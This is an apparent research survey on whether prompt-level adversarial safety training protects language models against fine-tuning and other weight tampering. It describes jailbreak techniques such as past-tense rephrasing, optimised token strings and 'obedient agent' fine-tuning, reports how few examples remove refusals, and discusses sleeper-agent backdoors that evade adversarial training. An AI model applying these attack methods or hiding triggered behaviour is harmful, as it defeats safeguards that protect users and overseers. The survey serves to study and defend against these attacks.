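# Does adversarial safety training on prompts protect a model against changes to its weights?

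## Attacks through the prompt and attacks through the weights

Developers train large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a weapon. Attackers have two main ways around these refusals. They can word a prompt so that the model complies anyway (a jailbreak), or they can change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, usually by training it a little further on a small set of examples. Most safety training addresses jailbreaks by finding prompts that bring out harmful answers and training the model to refuse them. This leaves open whether the training still protects a model after someone changes its weights.

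### Where an attacker can intervene

A language model is a function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is the model's weights, often billions of numbers. The input includes the user's message and any text before it, such as the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), earlier turns of the conversation and worked examples. The function returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the model writes an answer one token at a time by sampling from those probabilities. The input varies between users, but the weights are the same for everyone. The model also computes intermediate values at each layer, called activations (h). An attacker can therefore change the prompt (x becomes x′), the activations (h becomes h + δ) or the weights (θ becomes θ + Δθ).

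Changing the prompt takes only ordinary access to the model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared eight ways of doing this. These included translating requests into Zulu or Scots Gaelic, wrapping them in layered science-fiction stories, putting twenty question-and-answer pairs in front of them in which the assistant complies, and appending twenty tokens that a search program had optimised over 250 steps. Testers cannot try every prompt, because there are far more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*). The worst behaviour they find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst behaviour that prompts can produce.

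Changing the activations requires control over the computation itself. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a simple version, in which the experimenters add a normalised random vector δ to the activation of one layer and the remaining layers compute from the altered values. An attacker can also optimise δ to make the model comply with harmful requests.

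Changing the weights produces a different model. The usual method is fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model, but *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists others that need no harmful intent, such as hardware faults, random noise and quantisation (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory). Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, can change it in all these ways. Some companies keep their weights secret but sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, and the company runs the training and gives the customer access to the result. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, judged that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

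Researchers use "tampering" to mean changes to a model's activations or weights rather than its input. Altering a prompt affects the answer to that prompt, while altering the weights can affect the answer to every later prompt from any user.

### Refusal training and fine-tuning

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. Pretraining gives the model knowledge and fluency but does not reliably make it refuse harmful requests. Alignment training comes next. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people preferred. The model learns to refuse during alignment training because the data include harmful requests for which the desired answer is a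 refusal.

Many of those requests come from red-teaming, the search for inputs or modifications that make a model misbehave. Early red teams wrote harmful requests by hand, and later ones also used programs to search for prompts. Adversarial training means training a model on the worst cases that a real or simulated attacker can find. Those cases have mostly been prompts. Che and colleagues note that Meta's red-teaming of Llama 2 and Llama 3 reportedly included no tampering, even though Meta released the weights of both models.

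Fine-tuning uses much the same machinery as alignment training, on a smaller dataset and often in someone else's hands. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as an optimisation problem. The dataset holds m examples, each with a system prompt sᵢ, a user message uᵢ and a target response aᵢ. Fine-tuning looks for the weight change Δθ that minimises

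Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where p is the probability that the model with the new weights assigns to the target response. The sum falls as the target responses become more probable. It has no term for the requests that the model used to refuse, so nothing in the objective holds the old refusals in place while the weights move.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer values. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. The method freezes such a matrix W₀, of size d × k, and learns only an addition BA, so that the layer computes with W₀ + BA. B has size d × r and A has size r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. For GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, the paper found that a rank of one or two can suffice where the full rank is 12,288. The number of trainable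 values can drop to 0.01% of the original, and at rank four the learned addition takes up 35 megabytes, against 350 gigabytes for a complete copy of the model. Everyone, including attackers, can therefore fine-tune a model with fewer computing resources.

### Measuring harm

To compare attacks, researchers put a fixed list of harmful requests to a model and count the ones it fulfils. The attack success rate is that count as a share of the list. With n requests and at most K attempts at each, Nguyen and colleagues define it as

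ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[at least one response to request i counts as a success],

where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The result depends on K. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works one time in a hundred succeeds about 60% of the time for someone who tries it 90 times.

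The measured success rate depends even more on who or what judges whether an attack succeeded. The crudest judge is a program that scans the response for stock refusal phrases and records a success if it finds none. By that standard, translating requests into languages such as Zulu succeeded in 96.0% of 150 cases. When a language model scored the same attack by stricter written criteria, the rate was 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the attack's answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

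The stricter criteria come from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, who wanted to measure how much a response would help someone with harmful aims. A language model reads the request and the response, marks whether the response is a refusal (1 or 0), and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. The evaluator rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and computes

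score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal or an answer with no content scores 0. On 1,361 responses that human labellers had also rated, the StrongREJECT score was too high by 0.012 on average, while the search for refusal phrases was too high by 0.484. One reason for the gap is that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable. Souly and colleagues showed this with Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any fall in its score had to come from lost ability. The jailbreaks that best bypassed refusals in other models also tended to lower Dolphin's scores.

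Loss of ability is a larger worry when the weights change, since a badly chosen fine-tuning run can damage the whole model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore count a model as successfully tampered with only if it complies with more harmful requests and largely keeps its general ability, which they define as a relative fall of at most 10% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When they dropped the ability condition and chose fine-tuning settings for harmfulness alone, the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B went from 59% correct answers on MMLU-Pro to 18%. A model this damaged complies readily but can give little harmful help. Tamper resistance, in this sense, is how well a safeguard survives tampering that leaves general ability largely intact.

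### The fine-tuning results of 2023

In October 2023 two groups showed how little fine-tuning it takes to remove refusals. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's paid service, and the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories taken from OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmfulness rate is the share of responses that scored 5.

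*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* tested three kinds of training data. The first was a handful of harmful requests with compliant answers. The second was ten hand-written conversations that had no harmful content but taught the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent" and should open its answers with an affirmative phrase. The third was Alpaca and Dolly, ordinary public datasets for teaching models to follow instructions.

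| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

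The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20, and the one on Llama took five gradient steps (small updates to the weights).

The "obedient agent" row is the closest to a comparison between the two routes. Before fine-tuning, both models received a system prompt telling them to be absolutely obedient, and neither gave any responses with the top harm score. After fine-tuning on ten examples of the same role-play, the prompt worked on most instructions. The comparison is not clean, because the fine-tuned models still had the prompt during the test.

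The rise in harmful responses after harmless fine-tuning was smaller and harder to explain. Qi and colleagues suggested that the models might be forgetting their earlier training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training for harmlessness. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, which suggests that the size of the weight change is part of the cause.

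Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, obtained even higher rates on eight open-weight chat models from five organisations. They asked GPT-4 for questions that OpenAI's usage policy forbade it to answer, got an older OpenAI model to answer them, and fine-tuned each chat model on 100 of the resulting pairs, which took at most an hour on one graphics processor. They then tested the models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, categories they had kept out of the training data. The models violated the rules on between 0% and 25.5% of questions before the attack and on between 98.0% and 99.5% afterwards. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, which Meta had trained on roughly 100,000 safety examples, 50 harmful examples raised the rate to 93.0%.

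Yang and colleagues also found that the attack barely changed the models' general ability. Llama-2-13B-Chat averaged 55.8 on six benchmarks before the attack and 55.1 after it, and the other models changed about as little. Although the training data was in English, the attack also worked in other languages. The attacked Llama model violated the rules on 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French, compared with fewer than 20% before. So the fine-tuning taught the models very little, since they already had the knowledge and the languages. Instead, the 100 examples removed their tendency to refuse harmful requests.

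Qi and colleagues concluded from such results that existing safety methods restrict how a model responds to prompts, and that nobody had designed them to survive later fine-tuning. Three years later, Hossain and colleagues still found at least one tampering attack that pushed each of 21 open-weight models above a StrongREJECT score of 0.74.

### The coverage hypothesis

One explanation, the coverage hypothesis, is that safety training protects a model only against the kinds of perturbation used in training, so prompt-only training leaves the model undefended against changes to its weights. Adversarial training on prompts measures the harm in f(x; θ) for many inputs x at the current weights and adjusts θ to reduce it. It never measures the harm in f(x; θ + Δθ), the behaviour of the model that a later fine-tuning run would produce. Training on prompts might still make models with nearby weights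 safer by accident, but according to the coverage hypothesis, it does not. Four predictions follow from this hypothesis.

1. Robustness from training on prompts does not lower harmfulness after fine-tuning. Suppose that two models differ only in that one has had extra adversarial training on prompts, and that both then go through the same harmful fine-tuning. They should end up about equally harmful, however much better the first one resisted jailbreaks.
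2. Protection weakens even in prompt space, for prompts unlike the ones in training.
3. Training on simulated weight changes protects against similar weight changes.
4. That protection ends outside what the developers simulated, for example when an attacker trains for longer, at a different learning rate or on another kind of data.

Some early evidence supports the prediction about unfamiliar prompts. Souly and colleagues found that adding optimised strings of tokens to the end of a request worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but failed on the newer GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B, perhaps because the developers had trained the newer models against them. Jailbreaks in which a second language model rewrites the request persuasively still worked on all three. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in experiments where the researchers controlled the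 training. Training against small word swaps did not reliably help against content that an attacker inserts into the text, and in models that rerank search results it was sometimes associated with lower robustness. The models in this study score text rather than write it, so the result is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

Other explanations could account for the same weakness. Safety training may change the weights only slightly, so that a few steps undo it. Qi and colleagues interpreted their ten-example result this way, describing "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so its influence may return the model to its earlier behaviour as soon as anyone resumes training. Or an attacker who controls the weights may simply have more power than one who controls the prompt, which would fit Che and colleagues' finding that their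 tampering attacks needed less computation than the best prompt attacks.

Any of these would make a prompt-trained model fail after fine-tuning, so that failure alone does not show that the coverage hypothesis is the right one. Experiments that train a model against weight changes are better for telling the explanations apart. If coverage is what matters, the model should resist only the kinds of attack simulated in training, and even a mild attack of another kind should succeed. If the attacker's power is what matters, mild attacks of any kind should fail, and familiar ones should succeed once the attacker trains for long enough.

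## How adversarial training on prompts works and how far it protects

In adversarial training on prompts, a red team first finds prompts that make the model fulfil harmful requests. The developers pair each prompt with the response they want, usually a refusal, and train the model further on these pairs. They mix in ordinary conversations, because a model trained only on refusals starts to refuse harmless requests too. The red team then attacks the retrained model, which may have new weaknesses, and the process repeats.

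### The objective and what it leaves out

Researchers write the loop as two nested optimisation problems:

min_θ E [ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(f(x′; θ), y) ]

Here x is a harmful request, y is the desired response, and A(x) is the set of altered versions of x the attacker may use. The loss L is large when the model gives y a low probability. The attacker solves the inner problem by choosing the x′ in A(x) that makes the loss largest. The developers solve the outer problem by adjusting θ to lower the average of that worst-case loss, written E, over the pairs of requests and responses in the training data.

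The objective comes from work on image classifiers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual version, in which A(x) contains every input x + δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε. Here ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change and ε is the largest size allowed. Pixel values vary smoothly, so a program can follow the gradient of the loss to a damaging δ. Text is harder to search because tokens are discrete and a prompt can share no words with the original while asking for the same thing. For language models, A(x) therefore amounts to the prompts that the developers' search method can reach in the time they give it. The search may also miss the worst prompt in the set.

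Training covers only the prompts that the search reaches and the kinds of harm in the requests x. It does not cover changes to the weights, which is the gap the coverage hypothesis describes. The model may still become safer outside A(x), since models generalise from their training data. How much safer depends partly on what developers put into A(x), and they have tried three main approaches.

### Refusal training on collected prompts

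The approach that takes the least compute skips the inner search. The developers collect prompts, write refusals for them, and train on this fixed list. They can add prompts between rounds, but nobody attacks the model while its weights are changing. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports that Meta trained its Llama 2 Chat models through multiple rounds of manual red-teaming.

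In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of one more round of refusal training on a model that already refuses most harmful requests. They generated harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to make the refusals more likely and the harmful answers less likely. The success rate fell from 19.7% to 3.9% for attacks using optimised token strings, and from 48.8% to 13.5% for attacks that fix the first words of the model's answer. But it rose from 8.9% to 14.3% for attacks in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. All these rates may be too high, because when they checked by hand, they found that in some cases most of the "successes" their automated judge counted were probably false.

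### Training against automatically optimised prompts

Mazeika and colleagues also introduced R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which searches for attack prompts during training. It uses GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), a program that optimises a string of tokens to make a harmful answer more likely. GCG takes about 20 minutes to produce one prompt against a model with seven billion weights, far too long to start afresh at every training step. R2D2 therefore keeps a pool of 180 prompts. At each of 500 training steps, it draws eight of them, runs GCG on them for five steps against the current weights, and then updates the weights. Every 50 steps, it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

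For each prompt x there is a target string t, the opening of a harmful answer, and a fixed refusal r. The update lowers the sum

−log(1 − p(t | x; θ)) − log p(r | x; θ) + L_SFT.

The first term grows without limit as the probability of the harmful opening t approaches 1, so it pushes the model away from t. The second term pulls the model towards the refusal. L_SFT is an ordinary training loss on helpful conversations, which keeps the model useful.

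Mazeika and colleagues applied R2D2 to the pretrained model Mistral 7B and compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers had built from Mistral 7B without safety training. They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat and many other models on 400 harmful text requests. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Kind of attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised token strings (GCG, used to train R2D2) | 69.5% | 5.5% | 32.5% |
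| Optimised token strings (AutoPrompt, an older program) | 60.5% | 5.5% | 15.3% |
| Jailbreak templates written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 0.8% |
| Requests rewritten repeatedly by a second model (PAIR) | 58.8% | 48.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, with a branching search (TAP) | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9.3% |

R2D2 cut the success of GCG by 64 percentage points and that of TAP by less than six. The attacks least like GCG kept working, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several kinds of attack. By contrast, Llama 2 7B Chat went through several rounds of training on human-written prompts, and it resisted human templates and fluent rewriting much better than it resisted optimised strings. The two models also differ in pretraining and in the amount of safety data used to train them, so the different training prompts may not explain the whole difference in what they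 resist.

These results fit the coverage hypothesis only loosely. R2D2 improved on Zephyr against every attack, including the human templates, which look nothing like GCG's strings. Some of that improvement probably came from learning to refuse at all. Without any attack, Zephyr complied with 83.0% of HarmBench's 200 standard requests, and R2D2 complied with 1.0%. Training against one kind of prompt made R2D2 more likely to refuse in general, but this protection was much weaker against fluent rewriting than against the strings it had trained on.

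### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts. Casper and colleagues split the model into a lower part, which turns the input x into activations h(x), and an upper part g, which turns the activations into an output. The objective becomes

min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(h(x) + δ), y) ].

The attacker now adds δ to the activations. Casper and colleagues reasoned that a model's activations represent concepts more compactly than text does, so a harmful behaviour that is hard to trigger with a prompt may be easier to trigger by changing the activations directly. They still aimed to protect against unforeseen inputs, and stated that they were not trying to stop an attacker with access to the activations. The training also covers some perturbed activations that no prompt could produce.

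In its original form the attack is untargeted, meaning that δ only has to make the desired output less likely. Casper and colleagues tested latent training on an image classifier, a text classifier and Llama-2-7b-chat. They scored each method by the area under the curve of its best trade-offs between robustness and ordinary performance. Against 18 kinds of unseen attack on the image classifier, latent training improved this score 68% more than training on perturbed inputs did. On the text classifier, where the unseen attacks were human-written, the difference was only 1.1%. Training the image classifier on perturbed inputs usually made it more vulnerable to the unseen attacks than before.

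Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted attack, which chooses δ to make a specific harmful answer ỹ more likely by minimising L(g(h(x) + δ), ỹ). They trained the model to refuse while that perturbation was in place. They perturbed four layers spread through the network, and also the embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this combination cut the success rate of optimised strings to 0.9% and of fixed openings to 6.8%. The success rate of repeated rewriting, which plain refusal training had raised, fell to 3.3%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%.

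The method also takes little compute. On Llama-2-7B-chat, Sheshadri and colleagues matched or beat R2D2 on all but one of their measures with less than 1/700 as many passes through the network. They could still break their model with prompts they found by hand. They also report that latent training made it harder for later fine-tuning to restore knowledge they had removed from a model.

Latent training, like training on prompts, keeps the weights fixed while the attacker searches, but the attacker perturbs the activations inside the network. Changing the lower layers' weights also changes these activations, so latent training covers some of what fine-tuning can do. It covers only changes that resemble a small δ on the activations.

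### Prompts unlike those in training

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) tested R2D2 on another unfamiliar kind of prompt, harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. GPT-3.5 Turbo rephrased each of 100 requests up to 20 times, and GPT-4 judged the answers. The attack success rate on GPT-4o was 1% for direct requests in the present tense, 57% after one rephrasing and 88% after up to 20. With up to 20 rephrasings, the rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 23% to 98% on R2D2.

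Llama-3 70B judged the same answers more strictly, giving success rates of 65% on GPT-4o and 56% on R2D2. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, and GPT-4 scored the attack at 84% on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview, though many of the answers gave an attacker less useful detail. The attack needs no access to the model's internals and no optimisation, yet its success rate on GPT-4o still increased greatly under all three judges.

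The same study tested whether adding past-tense prompts to the training closes the gap. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50 requests. The attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24% when refusals made up 2% of the training data, and to zero when they made up 5%. So the model generalised well to new harmful topics once it had been trained on the past-tense form, although its earlier training had generalised badly to that form. The model also refused more harmless requests on sensitive topics. It refused 3% of them before the fine-tuning, 6% when refusals made up 2% of the data, 22% when they made up 5%, and 61% when they made up 30%.

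Andriushchenko and Flammarion also note that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages but not to another tense. Whether a kind of prompt is familiar therefore depends on how the model represents it, which developers cannot easily predict. Future-tense prompts got past refusals less often than past-tense prompts on almost every model, though they still succeeded in 61% of cases on GPT-4o. The difference may be because models treat questions about history as less harmful, or because the training data contained more hypothetical requests.

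Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), whose team included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tuned their attacks to each defence in *The Attacker Moves Second*, whereas the attacks above took no account of the defences they faced. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Their attack methods included a gradient-based search, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, an evolutionary search, and an online competition with more than 500 participants. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

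Three of the 12 defenses relied on training the model against adversarial examples. StruQ and MetaSecAlign defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message that the model processes for a user. Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks by training the model to shift its activations on harmful content away from their usual values.

| Defence | Threat | Result of the adaptive attack |
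|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% success on HarmBench |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% success, against 2% for a fixed set of attacks |

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on the benchmarks that suited it, so their results cannot be used to rank the defences. They explain the failures by pointing to image classifiers, where training against a fixed or weak set of perturbations does not generalise. Only training that optimises the perturbations as it goes has produced real robustness, and then only to the space of attacks used in training. R2D2 trains this way with GCG attacks, and its results show the same limit.

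Both Casper and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues give reasons to doubt that limited coverage of attacks fully explains where adversarial training fails. Casper and colleagues cite earlier work in which text classifiers stayed somewhat vulnerable to the same method that had generated their training attacks. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computation, so the attacks may have succeeded partly because of that computation rather than because they were unfamiliar. On a subset of the tests, their evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants, taken together, 100%. The participants may have found kinds of prompt that no program was looking for, but there were hundreds of them, which may also explain part of their success.

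### Hidden triggers

Adversarial training can fail more seriously when a model misbehaves only on prompts that the red team has no reason to try. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built such models with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour. One trigger, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, was any prompt indicating that the year was 2024. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour persisted through further supervised training, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which left the behaviour better hidden.

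The min-max objective allows this outcome. If no prompt in A(x) contains the trigger, the model can lower its loss either by dropping the harmful behaviour or by confining it more strictly to prompts with the real trigger. Both give the same loss on every prompt the red team tries. Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoor in themselves, so their experiment showed how a hidden behaviour can survive training but did not measure how often one would arise by accident.

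Later work on latent training had mixed results. Casper and colleagues hoped that perturbing the activations would bring out a hidden behaviour without its trigger. This usually helped, but in some configurations training on perturbed inputs and training on perturbed activations both made a language model respond more strongly to its trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues combined targeted latent training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one of two answers. They found that the combination removed backdoors much better than DPO alone, without knowledge of the trigger, and suggested that it solves the problem in *Sleeper Agents*.

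That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The method works without the trigger, but it needs at least a vague description of the harmful response, because the attacker has to choose a target for δ. A developer who has no idea what a model might be hiding would have no target. The method does improve on prompt-only training in one way, since a developer who suspects a particular behaviour no longer has to guess which words bring it out.

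### Robustness to prompts in 2026

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, give attackers more text to influence. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained five open-weight reasoning models to process a disguised harmful request in the same way as the plain version, which the models already tended to refuse. For a plain request x and a rewritten version x′, activation consistency training minimises

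Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖h_θ(x′)[ℓ, t] − h_θ₀(x)[ℓ, t]‖²,

where θ₀ stands for the original weights, ℓ runs over the layers, and t runs over the last few tokens that the two prompts have in common. These are usually about six tokens of formatting that mark the start of the model's turn. Shah and colleagues compared this with output-level consistency training, which teaches the model to give the original model's answer to x when it receives x′. Each model trained on about 100 pairs of requests, plus 100 ordinary ones.

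Activation training cut the success rate of jailbreaks to 4% or less on four of the five models when the jailbreaks did not adapt to the defence. Shah and colleagues then followed the advice of Nasr and colleagues and used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each model. These attackers succeeded nearly every time on the undefended models and almost never on three of the five models given activation training. Output-level training protected the models much less reliably.

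Which kind of training protected better could depend on how the attacker worked. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, one fixed set of prompt injections succeeded 4.4% of the time after output-level training and 29.6% after activation training. Under the adaptive attacker, the rates were 57.4% after output-level training and 37.0% after activation training, so testing on the fixed set alone would have favoured the defence that was weaker against adaptive attacks. On the small Google model Gemma-4-E4B, neither kind of training held up against adaptive prompt injection.

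The jailbreak results are the best in this line of work, but the adaptive attacker partly resembled the attacks used in training. Shah and colleagues trained the defence on requests rewritten by PAIR and started the attacker from PAIR-style examples. They did not test gradient-based attacks or attacks by human experts, and they say it is unclear how the models behave after further fine-tuning. They also found that the defence amounts to a roughly linear shift in the activations. On Qwen3-8B, adding this shift to the undefended model made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply with most of them. Someone who runs the model can subtract the shift, which is not possible through prompts alone.

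Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, take the opposite view, that developers should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, so they measured how much computation an attacker needs. They applied three attacks, of at most ten steps each, to versions of the eight-billion-weight model Tulu 3 saved after successive stages of training: supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, DPO, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model for answers that a program can check. The table gives the success rates on 200 harmful requests.

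| Tulu 3 after | Optimised strings (GCG) | Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was most robust after supervised fine-tuning, and each later stage of training weakened it somewhat. An attacker using fixed templates needed about half as much computation to reach a 50% success rate on the final model as on the supervised one. The GCG figures probably understate what an attacker could achieve by running GCG for longer, since Nasr and colleagues note that it normally runs for 500 steps.

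As with R2D2 and Llama 2, extra safety training made Qwen3-4B more resistant to one kind of attack but not to others. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the model with a version that its developers had trained further for safety by reinforcement learning. The extra training reduced the success rate of repeated rewriting from 98% to 75% but barely changed that of fixed templates, which went from 86% to 83%. The success rate of optimised strings rose from 36% to 67%.

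The Tulu 3 results also bear on changes to the weights. The developers trained the model further with DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve it, not to attack it. Its resistance to jailbreaks still fell, as it did for the models that Qi and colleagues fine-tuned on harmless data.

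## Why resistance to prompts need not carry over to changed weights

The coverage hypothesis is based on the fact that training on prompts never measures the harm at the changed weights θ + Δθ. A short calculation shows what this makes possible in principle. How much it matters in real models depends on what safety training changes inside them, which researchers have studied through the models' outputs, weights and activations.

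### What the objective leaves free

Let L(θ) stand for the quantity that prompt training lowers, the average loss on the worst prompts the search can find. For a small change Δθ, the loss at the new weights is approximately

L(θ + Δθ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔθ + ½ ΔθᵀHΔθ.

Here g is the gradient, the slope of L with respect to each weight, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change (the curvature). Larger changes to the weights require further terms.

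Training on prompts pushes L(θ) down. It also tends to shrink g, because gradient descent stops only where the slope is zero. But it puts no upper limit on H. For example, a model with a single weight w and the loss L = kw² ends training at w = 0 with a loss of zero, whatever the value of k. Moving w by 0.1 then raises the loss to 0.01 when k = 1 and to 10 when k = 1,000. Tests on prompts give the same result for both models, because they measure the loss only at w = 0.

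The gradient term does not vanish in practice either. Developers mix ordinary conversations into safety training, so they minimise something like L + λU, where U is the loss on helpful answers and λ sets its weight. At the minimum the two gradients cancel, so g = −λ∇U. If a customer then fine-tunes the model on more helpful conversations, taking a small step Δθ = −η∇U, the gradient term becomes λη‖∇U‖², which is positive unless ∇U is zero. The safety loss rises even though the customer's data contain nothing harmful. This would fit the 2023 suggestion that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

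The calculation shows only that the training objective does not constrain these terms. Training might still happen to end where the curvature is low, and the model would then tolerate small changes to its weights. Sharpness-aware training and adversarial weight perturbation, which a later section covers, add these terms to the objective.

### A model with two weights

A toy model with two weights, a and c, computes the score a·h + c·d and refuses a request when the score is above 0. Here h represents harmful content and equals 1 for every harmful request, while d represents the wording and can be anywhere from −1 to 1. Someone who attacks through the prompt chooses d, while someone who fine-tunes the model changes a and c.

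Models with weights (1, 0.1) and (10, 1) both refuse every wording, since even the worst wording, d = −1, gives them scores of 0.9 and 9. Every prompt attack therefore has a 0% success rate on both. A model with positive c starts to fail when a falls to c, because the wording d = −1 then gives a score of 0. The smallest weight change that brings a model to this point has length (a − c)/√2, which is about 0.64 for (1, 0.1) and 6.4 for (10, 1).

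The difference appears during fine-tuning. Suppose the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the score, and an attacker trains it to comply with the wording d = −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent makes the weights (1, 0.1) fail after 8 steps and the weights (10, 1) fail after about 50.

The toy model also shows how training on prompts could help by accident. The two models refuse equally often, but the loss on the worst wording is 0.34 for (1, 0.1) and 0.0001 for (10, 1). Continuing to train after the model refuses everything would push (1, 0.1) towards (10, 1), making it harder to fine-tune. However, the weights (10, 1) are ten times (1, 0.1), and an attacker can scale up the learning rate as well. At a learning rate of 1, the model with weights (10, 1) fails after 5 steps.

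### Changes to the input and changes to the weights

The two kinds of attack are not independent. Consider one linear layer, which multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W. If an attacker adds ε to the input, the output changes by Wε. The weight change

ΔW = Wε xᵀ/‖x‖²

has the same effect on that input, because ΔWx = Wε(xᵀx)/‖x‖² = Wε. The matrix ΔW has rank one, meaning that it is the product of a single column and a single row. Its size is ‖Wε‖/‖x‖. So if a layer behaved safely on x under every weight change up to some size, it would also behave safely under every input change that corresponds to one of them.

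A change to the weights can produce outputs that no input could produce before. Let W = diag(1, 0), so that the input (x₁, x₂) gives the output (x₁, 0). The second output is zero for every input, but changing the lower-right entry of W from 0 to 1 makes it x₂. If the model complied with harmful requests only when the second output was positive, it would refuse every harmful request before this change and comply afterward whenever x₂ was positive. Trained matrices rarely contain exact zeros, but small values have a similar effect. With W = diag(1, 0.001) and x = (1, 1), raising the second output by 1 takes a weight change of 1 or an input change of 1,000. Prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which may not allow so large an input change.

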